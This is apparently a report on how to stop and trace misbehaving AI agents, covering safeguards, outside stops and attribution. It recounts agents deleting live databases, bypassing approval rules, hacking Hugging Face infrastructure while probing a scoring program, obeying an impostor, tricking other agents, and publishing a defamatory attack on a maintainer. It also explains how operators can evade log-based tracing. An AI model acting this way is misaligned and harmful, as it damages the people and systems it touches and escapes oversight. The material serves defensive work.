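| Unclear role: users did not know they were dealing with an AI, or in what capacity it acted | 88 | 63 | 25 |
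| Insufficient control: users could not easily pause, redirect or restrict the agent | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| No timely intervention: people saw the failure too late to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Drift: behavior moved away from its purpose over repeated use | 56 | 43 | 13 |
| Unhealthy dependency on the agent | 54 | 49 | 5 |
| Overextended authority: permission for one purpose spread to others | 44 | 16 | 28 |
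| Failed intervention: an attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a human did not restore control | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair: people could not undo or correct the result | 42 | 22 | 20 |
| Limited visibility: users could not see what the agent was doing | 38 | 19 | 19 |

The rows add up to more than 695 because one incident can involve several failures.

The most striking row for anyone leaving an agent alone is "no timely intervention", which applies to 22% of the high-autonomy incidents and 1% of the others. These percentages cover publicized incidents, so they don't measure how often agents fail, and Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from differences between the counts. The researchers also checked 280 records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, though all 23 fitted the existing categories.

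### Software versions of the vehicle safeguards

Five of the safeguards for robotaxis have reasonable counterparts in software. An operator can test each one before leaving.

| Robotaxi | Software agent | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk condition | Safe idle state with no half-finished transaction | Cut the connection halfway through a trial task, then look for gaps and duplicates |
| Staffed emergency line | Monitored contact who can stop the program and cancel its credentials | Send an alert at night and time how long the stop takes |
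| Geofence | List of services the agent may not enter, enforced outside the model | Tell the agent to open a forbidden service and check that the connection fails |
| Override | Credentials that someone else can revoke | Have that person revoke one, then see what the agent can still do |
| Immobilization report | Log on a system the agent cannot change | Reconstruct a trial run from the log alone |

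Whether an agent can stop safely depends on the order of its steps. If an agent pays an invoice but stops before marking it as paid, the next run may pay it again. The operator can prevent this by giving each payment a unique reference, so that the bank rejects a duplicate. An agent that moves files should copy each one, check the copy and only then delete the original. If it stops partway, it leaves an extra file instead of a missing one.

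Freezing a program does not guarantee a safe state. OpenShell, NVIDIA's system for confining agents, freezes an agent if the supervising program disconnects. This prevents further actions, but it can leave a transaction half finished, much as a robotaxi that stops can block a traffic lane.

The contact needs the authority and means to act. A colleague who receives an agent's alerts but has no access to its computer or accounts would not meet the standard California sets for robotaxi companies' remote staff. The contact also needs a manageable number of requests, because tired reviewers start approving everything.

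Operators often write an agent's limits into its instructions, where they are weakest. An agent made by the software company Replit deleted a company's live database despite an explicit freeze on changes. OpenShell instead gives the agent no direct network access. A separate program checks each connection against a policy and adds the real credential only if the policy allows the connection. This check can still miss an oversized order, because orders for $50 and $50,000 can use the same permitted connection to a supplier.

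Two cases from Wang and colleagues show why an agent needs its own narrow credentials:

- In December 2025, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug. It bypassed a rule that two people must approve such changes, and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.
- An agent running in the coding tool Cursor used a credential that the company PocketOS had obtained for managing internet domains. The credential also allowed deletion, and the agent erased the live database and its backups in about nine seconds.

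The log should record what the agent plans to do as well as what it has done. An attacker once tricked a trading agent into queuing a transfer of about $106,200 in cryptocurrency, and nobody saw the instruction until the money was gone. The log should also include refused actions, which can reveal a problem before any harm occurs. The agent's explanation is a poor substitute for the log, because it may be plausible but not match the agent's commands.

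### Where the comparison fails

Unlike a robotaxi, an agent can run in many copies or start other agents. The operator should therefore limit how many can run, give each its own credential and make sure one action can cancel them all.

Before an agent runs unattended, its operator should attach an identifier and a working contact to it. Otherwise, someone whose system the agent damages may see only an account name or a network address and not know who runs it.

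A staffed line is least useful when an agent acts quickly. Someone who answered at California's 30-second limit would have picked up about 20 seconds after PocketOS lost its database. Actions this fast and harmful need a safeguard that works without a human.

Stopping an agent may not end the harm it is causing. An Australian telecommunications company's agent repeatedly sent technicians to jobs by mistake, and stopping the software would not have recalled the technicians already on their way. The operator needs a list of the actions the agent has started and a way to cancel them.

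The operator also does not control other organizations' systems. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems in which one organization governs every agent from shared and open environments, where no single organization does. An operator can shut down its own copies of an agent but may have no power over another company's agent that is acting on messages those copies sent.

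### Authority that runs out

All these safeguards are easier to rely on if the agent's permission ends unless someone extends it. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a system built partly on this idea, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The operator registers the agent and identifies the person or company legally responsible for it.
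2. That person or company approves a mandate. It pairs ordinary legal language with rules that software can check, such as a spending ceiling.
3. The agent receives a signed credential and a copy of the rules. A separate component checks each significant act and can allow it, refuse it, refer it to a person or forward it to a central service.
4. If the responsible party withdraws the agent's authority, the central service cancels its credential and those of any agents working under it.
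5. If the agent loses contact, it can continue under its copy of the rules until it reaches limits set in advance. Its authority then narrows, pauses or ends without anyone sending a message.

A detached agent therefore loses its authority by default, but only some time after it loses contact. This delay keeps a brief network fault from ending a day's work. However, the operator must choose the limits carefully, because an agent with a month-long mandate could act for a month after its owner died.

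The mandate can also require check-ins, which the paper calls "call-home" clauses. In its example, an agent must call five times every 24 hours to ask how many movie tickets to buy, and must buy none if no call is answered. This rule suits an orphaned agent well because it prevents purchases when nobody is there to approve them. Check-ins are optional in the architecture, so an operator who wants them has to add them to the mandate.

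Expiry also limits the damage when a company does not receive notice that a credential has been canceled. If credentials last an hour, the company will accept the canceled one for at most another hour.

An approval can also be out of date by the time an agent acts on it. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes this gap between approving an action and carrying it out. For example, an agent might get permission at noon to shut down an idle server, then shut it down at midnight, when customers are using it. The proposed remedy is to check current conditions, and whether the permission still stands, immediately before acting.

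The architecture is still a proposal. Its protocol for showing an agent's authority to other companies lacks a detailed technical specification, and Blycha and colleagues leave tests of its effects to future work. It also relies on other parties to check that authority. A program can keep running after its authority expires, and a copy on someone else's hardware could still deal with any service that does not require a valid credential.

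Many services already issue short-lived credentials, so operators can use them now to stop an orphaned agent. Renewal should depend on a person, or on a separate monitor that needs a person's confirmation from time to time. If the agent's own program renews the credentials automatically, expiry limits what a thief can do with a stolen copy but does not stop an orphaned agent.

### How much can happen before someone intervenes

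An operator can estimate an agent's exposure by multiplying its actions per minute by the minutes until someone can intervene. In this invented example, an agent orders spare parts at $5 each and can place 12 orders a minute. It starts ordering unnecessary parts at midnight, and the operator finds out at 8 a.m.:

12 orders × 480 minutes = 5,760 orders, costing $28,800

A contact who could stop the agent within 10 minutes would cut this to 120 orders and $600. The table shows what automatic limits would do if nobody intervened before morning, assuming the fault begins just after a renewal and a separate monitor refuses the next one.

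| Limit | One agent | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,760 orders, $28,800 | 57,600 orders, $288,000 |
| Credential that lasts 15 minutes | 180 orders, $900 | 1,800 orders, $9,000 |
| $200 spending cap for each copy | 40 orders, $200 | 400 orders, $2,000 |
| $200 spending cap shared by all copies | 40 orders, $200 | 40 orders, $200 |

The single agent would reach its spending cap in three minutes and 20 seconds, well before its credential expired. But the cap doesn't limit actions that cost no money. If the agent were sending offensive emails at the same rate, it would continue until the credential expired, after 180 messages. Most operators should therefore use both a spending cap and an expiring credential.

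The monitor is the weak point in this example. It might detect a sudden jump in orders but renew the credential for an agent that buys the wrong part at a normal rate. The agent would then keep buying the wrong part until a person checked.

Multiplying an agent's action rate by time also understates the danger when one action can do most of the damage. An agent erased PocketOS's data in nine seconds, enough time for only one or two actions at 12 a minute. Neither a credential that expired after 15 minutes nor a spending cap would have helped. The company needed a credential that could not delete the database, or a backup that the agent could not reach.

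### The cost of stopping by mistake

Strict limits will sometimes stop an agent that is working properly. Suppose it must check in every hour and 1% of check-ins fail for harmless reasons, such as a lost phone signal. Over 24 check-ins, the chance of at least one false shutdown is 1 − 0.99^24, or about 21%.

Waiting for two missed check-ins in a row would reduce that chance to about 0.2% a day, if the failures were independent. It would also double the time a faulty agent could run, from one hour to two, allowing up to 1,440 orders instead of 720 at 12 orders a minute. But failures often occur together, because a phone that is out of range at 2 a.m. may still be out of range at 3 a.m. A second contact on a different network would help more than a longer wait.

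Whether to stop after a missed check-in depends on the cost of each mistake. If a needless stop costs *S*, a fault left running costs *H*, and stopping would prevent all of that harm, the agent should stop when the chance of a real fault is greater than:

*S* ÷ (*S* + *H*)

If a needless stop costs $200 and an uncorrected fault costs $9,800, stopping makes sense when the chance of a fault exceeds 2%. If a needless stop would cost $4,900, perhaps because customers' orders would miss a deadline, the threshold rises to 33%.

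An operator can often restrict an agent instead of shutting it down completely or letting it run unchanged. Blycha and colleagues propose narrowing an agent's powers where a shutdown would be too costly, but warn that even this, done wrongly, could put the agent's principal in breach of contract. An agent that handles customer complaints might lose the power to issue refunds after one missed check-in but keep answering questions until the third. Its permission to delete records should expire first, since deletions may be irreversible and can usually wait until morning.

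## Stopping a software agent from outside

Spending caps and expiring credentials help only if the operator sets them up in advance. If an agent has no such limits and nobody answers for it, someone else has to impose an outside stop, meaning one that does not come from the principal.

### Who can stop what

Six kinds of organization may be able to help. The speeds below are rough estimates and assume that someone is on duty.

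| Who | What they can see | How fast they can act | What keeps running | Evidence to save first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected service, such as a shop receiving false orders | The agent's actions on its own systems, but often not who sent it | Seconds to minutes after noticing | The agent, and its work everywhere else | Access logs and copies of affected machines |
| Platform where the agent posts or trades | The account, its messages and its contacts | Minutes, or days if the report waits in a queue | The program, and its accounts elsewhere | Messages, account details and login records |
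| Credential issuer | When and where the agent used the credential | Seconds, though open sessions may last longer | The program, with any other credentials it holds | The credential's history and permissions |
| Hosting company | The customer, the server and its traffic, but usually not the agent's purpose | Minutes after accepting a request | Copies on other servers | A copy of the server's disk and memory |
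| Model provider | The account, the program's requests and the model's replies | Minutes, if it can identify the account | The program, which may switch to another model | Requests, replies and account records |
| Court or agency | The evidence that others bring | Hours to weeks | Anything the order does not cover | Dated copies of the other evidence |

Perez lists six places where someone can interrupt an agent: the model, the program's connections to other services, the server running the program, the servers running the model, the processors in those servers, and the power supply. Interrupting an agent at any one of these places is unlikely to stop it completely.

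Suppose an agent buys concert tickets and resells them. If the model provider closes the agent's account, the program may still place orders that the model has already written. The hosting company can shut down the program, but tickets already listed stay on sale. If the agent uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, there may be no model provider to contact.

Cutting the power can also corrupt the logs that investigators need. A hosting company can often avoid this by disconnecting the server from the network and copying its disk and memory before shutting it down.

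A service can usually block an unwanted program on its own systems, although the law is not fully settled. In 2000, a US court ordered a company to keep its automated program off eBay after eBay's technical blocks failed. LinkedIn's dispute with the data-collection company hiQ lasted more than five years and ended in a settlement that kept hiQ off LinkedIn. Perez expects arguments about blocking AI agents to start from such cases. A service that broke into the agent's server to stop it would have a much weaker legal position, because the break-in might itself be a computer crime.

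Courts can act even when nobody knows who is responsible. In cases against unnamed defendants, they have issued orders to disable botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. But investigators must first find the servers to disable, and the harm continues while they look.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had to stop a group of agents without knowing whose they were. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards turned off. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of August 26 and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Times are in UTC.

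- June 27. An alert at OpenAI leads staff to unusual activity in a test. The on-call team advises that stopping the test is not necessary.
- July 5. OpenAI discovers that someone has taken control of an internal system. It takes the system offline, preserves its storage and revokes the agents' credentials. Testing resumes on July 7.
- July 11 to 13. Over a weekend, agents run code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and download four private code repositories.
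- Week of July 13. Hugging Face detects and contains the intrusion.
- July 16. Hugging Face discloses the intrusion publicly and says that it has reported it to law enforcement. It does not know which AI model is behind the agents.
- July 17. OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data.
- July 19. An alert at 12:03 p.m. warns OpenAI of unusual activity in its own systems. At 5:37 p.m., staff begin stopping the tests.
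- July 20. OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with another company, and contacts Hugging Face to have them replaced. Hugging Face has already replaced two of them because of the intrusion.
- July 21. OpenAI announces that its models were responsible.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a language model that sorts security alerts and looks for connections between them. The company then closed the weaknesses the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It could do this without knowing the source of the intrusion because it was working on its own systems. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend coverage had been weak.

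But Hugging Face had stopped only the intrusion, not the agents. Six days later, agents in OpenAI's tests were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

During the investigation, Hugging Face tried to analyze the agents' activity with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours work that would usually take days. Other organizations would be wise to choose and test such a model before they need it.

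The log Hugging Face analyzed contained more than 17,000 events, but the post that gives this figure also mentions "tens of thousands of automated actions". Some actions may not have been logged, or one event may have covered several. The event count is the safer figure to quote.

### How OpenAI learned that the agents were its own

OpenAI (2026) said in its July 21 announcement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the July 19 alert, which concerned OpenAI's own systems, but nobody yet connected it with Hugging Face. Comparing both companies' records revealed the connection. The credentials matched, and in its own investigation Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. If either company had cleaned up without keeping records, the source might have stayed unknown for much longer.

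Accounts of the incident differ on several points:

- First contact. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates OpenAI's first inquiry to July 16, based on a conference talk by the company. OpenAI's later written report gives July 17 and is probably more reliable.
- Time to attribution. Perez writes that OpenAI traced the intrusion four days after Hugging Face stopped it. The four days seem to run from the July 16 disclosure. The last activity that OpenAI lists on Hugging Face's systems was on July 13, a week before the attribution.
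- Number of agents. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents found a way to communicate. Perez, citing the investigators, writes that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 of them joined the attack.
- Motive. OpenAI first said that the agents were looking for the test's solutions. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, spent six days on site at OpenAI and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scoring program worked.
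- The unreleased model. OpenAI initially called one of the models "pre-release", then clarified a week later that it was a research prototype never intended for release.
- Earlier activity. The News International's *OpenAI autonomous agents probed Hugging Face for vulnerabilities weeks before major breach* (2026) reported that agents had compromised two Hugging Face user accounts before July. OpenAI had already disclosed misuse of Hugging Face accounts on May 26, but found no evidence that it was connected to the July intrusion. It is unclear whether both accounts describe the same events.

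OpenAI had full authority over the agents but took days to stop everything. On July 20, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used to exchange messages. By July 23, the company believed it had shut down every workload that used the prototype's family of models. On July 29, it found another version still running.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior. It expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of a severe alert. This reverses the approach of June 27, when staff let a suspicious test continue. On July 19, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first stops. Less than three hours after the alert, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and access tokens, which a pause within an hour could have prevented.

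OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. That is plausible, but an alert helps only if someone acts on it, so the company is defining who can pause a test, notify affected organizations and approve a restart.

### Four questions about any stop

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez argues that a "kill switch" is the wrong model for stopping AI agents, because a switch is useless unless someone has the authority to use it and knows when to do so. He analyzes stops along four dimensions:

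| Dimension | Question | On an escalator | In the Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical affordances | What can someone stop, where, how fast and at what risk? | A button stops the whole machine, though riders may fall | Each company could stop only what ran on its own systems |
| Interruption authority | Who may stop it, and against whose objections? | Anyone present | Hugging Face could block the agents; OpenAI could end the tests |
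| Epistemic triggers | What evidence justifies a stop? | A visible danger | Connected security alerts persuaded Hugging Face; one alert did not persuade OpenAI's staff in June |
| Epistemic standing | Whose knowledge counts? | Any bystander's | Each security team's, but neither could identify the source alone |

A stop button only helps if people know that they can and should use it. In February 2026, a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator near Boston. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the stop button, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind people to use the button. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

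Software agents are hard to stop from outside because the danger may be visible only in a log, several companies control different parts of the system, and the agent may work around a block. A capable agent might also conceal the evidence that would justify stopping it.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also studied reports in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI. He began with 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026, set aside 80 that he had used to develop his categories, and excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. That left 1,213:

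| What happened | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Someone or something stopped the system | 241 | 20% |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 | 28% |
| A stop was technically possible, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority | 506 | 42% |
| The technology for a stop was missing | 126 | 10% |

He found no case in which a stop was impossible even in principle. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cutoff inside the system. Companies withdrew their own products in 76 cases, government agencies ordered 58 stops, and courts ordered 41. Platforms and infrastructure companies imposed the other 34.

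In 2016, a security robot at a California shopping mall ran into a small child and continued its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez counts this as a case with no stop because a withdrawal after the harm is complete does not qualify as one.

In 30 of the 35 cases where a stop for an autonomous system was possible but absent, the problem was missing technology, rather than the missing authority that was usual with deepfakes, fraud and biased decisions. However, 23 of those 30 cases involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so this is weak evidence about software agents.

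Perez did not classify the incidents by hand. Two AI models from competing companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, did so independently. They agreed on what had stopped the system, if anything, in 80% of cases. That is less impressive than it sounds. Because most incidents involved no stop, the models would have agreed about 63% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance, was therefore:

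(0.80 − 0.63) ÷ (1 − 0.63) = 0.46

In 60% of cases, the models agreed on whether a stop was feasible. Their kappa was only 0.32, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Perez settled the disagreements between the models under rules he fixed in advance, although he had already looked at disagreements in a sample of 200 incidents. Two models can also agree on a wrong answer. He rechecked 24 incidents on which they had agreed, choosing mostly difficult ones, and changed the answers for five.

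The split between legal and technical gaps is the least certain result. Perez has no measure of agreement for it, and under his rules he classified harm from deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap. Someone who thought the main problem was the lack of reliable filters would classify many of these cases as technical gaps.

The 80% figure also isn't the failure rate of attempts to stop an AI system, because often nobody tried, and people are less likely to report harm that someone quietly prevented. The evidence that institutions impose most stops is stronger, because they account for 209 of the 241 stops and the doubtful split does not affect that count.

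### Few laws require a stop

Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop provisions in seven: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two South Korean laws and a Vietnamese law.

Seven out of 40 somewhat exaggerates the scarcity. Perez counts 13 similar American laws on companion chatbots separately, and counting them as one would give seven out of 28. Several of the other documents are voluntary standards or company policies, which could not impose a binding legal duty.

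Even so, the seven offer little help with a runaway agent. California's law requires an AI company to revoke a customer's license if the customer removes the system's ability to label AI-generated content, a condition unrelated to whether an agent is causing damage. Only the EU, Vietnamese and older South Korean laws address stopping a running system. The EU gives that task to the company using the system and its human overseers, so no public authority can order them to press the stop button. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, but the recipient can refuse for good cause.

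None of the 40 documents covers the servers an agent runs on, so a victim who asks a hosting company for help must rely mainly on the company's own rules or persuade a court.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require large AI developers to be able to cut off a particular user or shut down a model completely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a serious incident. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. The bill would not cover hosting companies, so Perez proposes emergency powers that include them. Each order would give reasons, expire after a short time and state the conditions for a restart.

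### Obeying a stranger

An agent that stops too easily is also dangerous. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week experiment in which 20 researchers tried to make agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the same software that deleted Summer Yue's email, and had their own email accounts and access to the chat service Discord.

One researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of an agent's owner. In a channel where the agent had already dealt with the researcher, it detected that the user ID had not changed and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same name. There, the agent had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the researcher as its owner. It agreed to shut down, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and gave the researcher administrative access.

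Three other cases involved different kinds of mistaken stops:

- A justified complaint. An agent had published a researcher's name without permission. The researcher rejected its offers to fix this and demanded that it leave the server. The agent agreed and stopped helping other people, until its owner intervened more than an hour later and told it to stay.
- A request from another agent. A researcher persuaded an agent to follow a set of rules that the researcher could secretly edit. The agent then tried to trick other agents into shutting down.
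- A mistaken owner. An owner saw two agents replying to each other, thought they were in an endless loop and took one of them down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages.

The experiment shows that these failures can happen, but not how often they do. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner and failed before one succeeded. The agents used models from early 2026, and newer ones might be harder to fool.

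Yue's agent continued despite genuine orders to stop, and the agent on Discord obeyed a false one. Both agents had to decide for themselves whom to obey, and a better model would not remove that weakness. Storing the owner's permanent user ID would help on Discord, but an agent that also receives email would need a separate check for email. It is safer to handle stop commands in a separate program that verifies the sender and cuts off the agent's access, whatever the model produces.

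### What a stop request should prove

A company that receives a stop request has a similar problem to the agent on Discord, because an impostor could use the request to sabotage a competitor. Before acting, it should be able to answer six questions:

1. Who is asking? The company should confirm this through contact details it already has or can find independently, not those in the request.
2. What right do they have to ask? An owner can show control of the account, a victim can show that the agent is affecting its systems, and an official can produce an order and cite the law behind it.
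3. Which agent is it? The request should identify the account, network address or credential, with exact times and the time zone.
4. What harm will continue without a stop? Log extracts are much better evidence than a general complaint.
5. What exactly should stop, and is it safe to stop it? The request should ask for the narrowest effective measure and mention any tasks that could be dangerous to interrupt.
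6. When does the stop end? Someone must have the authority to lift it and know what evidence to look for.

In an emergency, responders can easily overlook what depends on the agent they are shutting down. In 2013, firefighters in Quebec put out a fire on a parked locomotive and shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The locomotive had been supplying air to the train's brakes, which slowly lost pressure. The train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, killing 47 people. Shutting down a software agent that controls equipment could cause similar harm if nobody knows which safety functions depend on it.

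A victim can prove that the agent is causing harm but usually can't prove any authority over it. Proof of harm should be enough for a narrow, temporary stop, such as blocking the agent's traffic to the victim's systems. A permanent shutdown should require the owner's consent, a legal order or very strong evidence.

The formula for missed check-ins, *S* ÷ (*S* + *H*), also works for complaints. Suppose a real attack would cause $5,700 in damage. If pausing a server would cost an innocent customer $300, the hosting company should pause it when the chance of a real attack is above 5%. If deleting the server would cost the customer $20,000, the threshold rises to 78%. The company should therefore pause first and ask for better evidence before doing anything permanent.

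### Who should answer for a wrongful stop

Railways have dealt with misuse of emergency alarms for more than a century. Anyone on a train can pull the alarm, but in London a person who does so "without reasonable cause" can be fined. That rule punishes abuse without penalizing a passenger who reasonably thought someone was in danger. Abuse still happens, and one British train company counted 219 malicious alarms in 2018. But fear of abuse can also lead to deaths. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicizing its escalator stop buttons because of possible pranks, and put up prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator.

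The same approach would suit software agents. Someone who impersonates an owner or invents evidence to stop an agent should be liable for all the resulting harm. Victims who make an honest, reasonable mistake should be spared that liability, at least if the stop was narrow and temporary, because they may otherwise hesitate while the damage grows.

A hosting company or model provider should answer for its own carelessness, such as deleting a server because of an unverified email. It should also answer for ignoring a well-supported request to stop an agent, because otherwise its safest policy would be to refuse every request. If it checked the request properly and chose a reversible measure, the law should protect it.

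Government agencies need a different kind of accountability, because an order can be genuine and still go too far. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone and did not fully restore access until July 1. The department gave no specific national-security finding. An agency should have to explain its evidence and submit to prompt review, even if some of it must stay secret.

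An operator should share responsibility if its agent shuts down for anyone who uses the owner's name. The impostor is more to blame, but the operator let the agent delete its own files without giving it a reliable way to recognize its owner.

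## Finding and notifying whoever runs the agent

Blocking an agent protects only the service that blocks it. Someone has to find the agent's operator to stop its activity elsewhere, learn why it misbehaved, or claim compensation. Police can trace a robotaxi by its license plate and send a noncompliance notice to the company that holds its permit, but a software agent may show only a username.

### The order of the search

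*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that neither the victim nor the company hosting the agent's AI model can usually trace an agent alone, because the victim does not know whose account is behind it and the company does not know which of its many sessions caused the harm. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face was one such case.

A victim should usually start with public information, which costs nothing, and work toward records that only a court can open.

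| Where to look | What it may reveal | Who can use it | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's account and stated contact | Owner's name, website or email address | Anyone | The contact is missing or false, or the agent answers the messages itself |
| Platform records | Sign-up email, login times and network addresses | Platform staff; police or litigants with legal process | The operator used a throwaway email and hid the network address |
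| Hosting and domain records | Customer's name and server logs | Anyone can look up the companies involved; only they can see the customer's details | The agent runs on the operator's own computer |
| Model provider's logs | Account that sent the requests | The provider, acting on a report | The provider has deleted the logs, or the agent uses an open model on the operator's computer |
| Payment trail | Person who paid for the server, domain or model | Banks and payment companies; police or litigants with legal process | The operator paid nothing or used cryptocurrency |
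| Legal process | Any of the records above | Police, prosecutors or a victim who sues | The company is abroad or no longer has the records |

The victim should ask every company to preserve its records on the first day, because logs may expire before a court acts. In the United States, a victim can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court for permission to subpoena the companies. Courts often want evidence that the claim has merit before they unmask an anonymous speaker. Police have stronger powers but must first take the case.

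An agent's description of itself is weak evidence of who runs it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical intruder that appears in network logs as "Claude 6.1-Agent". That name would not show that Anthropic ordered the intrusion, because Anthropic's customers can build agents on Claude and any program can use the name.

### Searching a model provider's logs

Chocron and colleagues propose a faster way to find the right account. An investigator puts a canary, a distinctive string such as a made-up reference code, where the agent will read it. The investigator then asks each model provider to search its logs for the string within a short period around that time. A match leads the provider to the account. In the researchers' tests, exact searches found every canary that had reached the model.

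An operator who wants to avoid detection can have a program rewrite everything before the model sees it, which would destroy the code. For these cases, the researchers planted combinations of ordinary traits, such as a caller's mood and way of speaking, and trained software to recognize them. When they planted five traits and required three to match, they found 96.4% of the marked conversations but also matched 1.5% of unmarked ones.

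If a large provider had 100,000 conversations active during the search period, that error rate would produce about 1,500 false matches. A stricter test, with nine traits and six required matches, would cut this to about 200 but find only 79% of the marked conversations. Matches from either test are only leads, so a provider should not suspend an account on this evidence alone.

An operator who knows the possible traits can also evade detection by rewriting the agent's messages. When the rewriting program had the full list, the five-trait test detected only 19.2% of marked conversations, down from 96.4%. In a separate test with nine traits, the search still found 84.7%, and the rewriting removed 28% of the names in the messages, which would make the agent worse at its job.

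The method is a proposal that the researchers tested on synthetic conversations, saved web pages and their own hacking challenges. It depends on providers keeping logs and agreeing to search them. Still, the simple code takes few resources and should work well when the agent's operator is careless rather than malicious.

### An open model on the owner's computer

If the agent runs on its owner's computer with an open model, there is no model provider or hosting company to ask, and there may be no payment to trace. Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents from their method.

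The best remaining lead is usually the platform where the agent has an account. The platform's login records may contain a network address, and the internet provider that assigned the address may know the subscriber. A victim would normally need legal process to get the address and the subscriber's identity. If the operator also hid the network address and signed up with a throwaway email, the victim may not be able to identify them unless they make a mistake or come forward.

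### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026 an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, wrote the main account of what followed in a series of posts. The AI Incident Database reproduces the first, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

- February 9 or 10. The agent submits its change. Manita and Amari (2026), in *Regulating the Machine Contributor*, give the earlier date, but Shambaugh places the submission within a burst of activity that began on Tuesday, February 10.
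- February 11. Shambaugh closes the request because matplotlib requires a human who understands each contribution. The agent publishes a post of about 1,100 words that accuses him of prejudice and insecurity and includes invented details. It then links to the post in the matplotlib discussion, as Willison (2026) showed in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.
- February 12. Shambaugh publishes his account and asks the operator to contact him, anonymously if they prefer. He wants to know which model the agent used and what its "soul" document, the file that defines its personality, contained.
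- About February 17. The operator replies anonymously, six days after the attack.

When Shambaugh made his request, the agent had already apologized but was still submitting code to other projects. In a follow-up post, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he had seen sided with the agent.

Shambaugh thought finding the agent's computer was impossible. It probably was for him, but police or a court might have obtained the login records of the agent's account on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code. He also had a sensible plan, preserved in the AI Incident Database, for checking anyone who claimed to own the agent. The person would send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts, which would prove control of the account without revealing a name.

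In a reply also in the AI Incident Database, the operator described a "social experiment" in fixing scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, in an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did. A canary might still have worked, because investigators need only one provider to find a match.

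The operator usually sent the agent replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its code, a typical answer was "you respond, dont ask me". A complaint sent to an agent may therefore do little to notify its operator, even if the agent passes it on.

### Did the agent act alone?

Shambaugh gave odds for three explanations:

| Explanation | His estimate | Evidence for | Evidence against |
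|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without instructions or review | 75% | It researched and wrote long posts faster than a person could; it apologized and attacked nobody else | Nobody can verify the operator's account |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator could send instructions at any time, waited six days and stayed anonymous | The operator had little reason to expect so much attention, and did eventually come forward |
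| A person pretended to be an agent | 5% | Shambaugh knew of no earlier attack like it, and people often pose as bots on Moltbook, a site for agents | The account was active day and night for 59 hours |

The activity record is his best forensic evidence. The account worked at regular intervals from Tuesday evening to Friday morning and published the attack eight hours into that period. This makes it very unlikely that a person was typing everything, but it is little evidence of whether the operator gave an order. An order could have been one short message, which would not have appeared in GitHub's public record.

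The operator's message contained spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts used straight apostrophes. These differences suggest that a person wrote the message and software wrote the posts, but they don't indicate who had the idea for the attack either.

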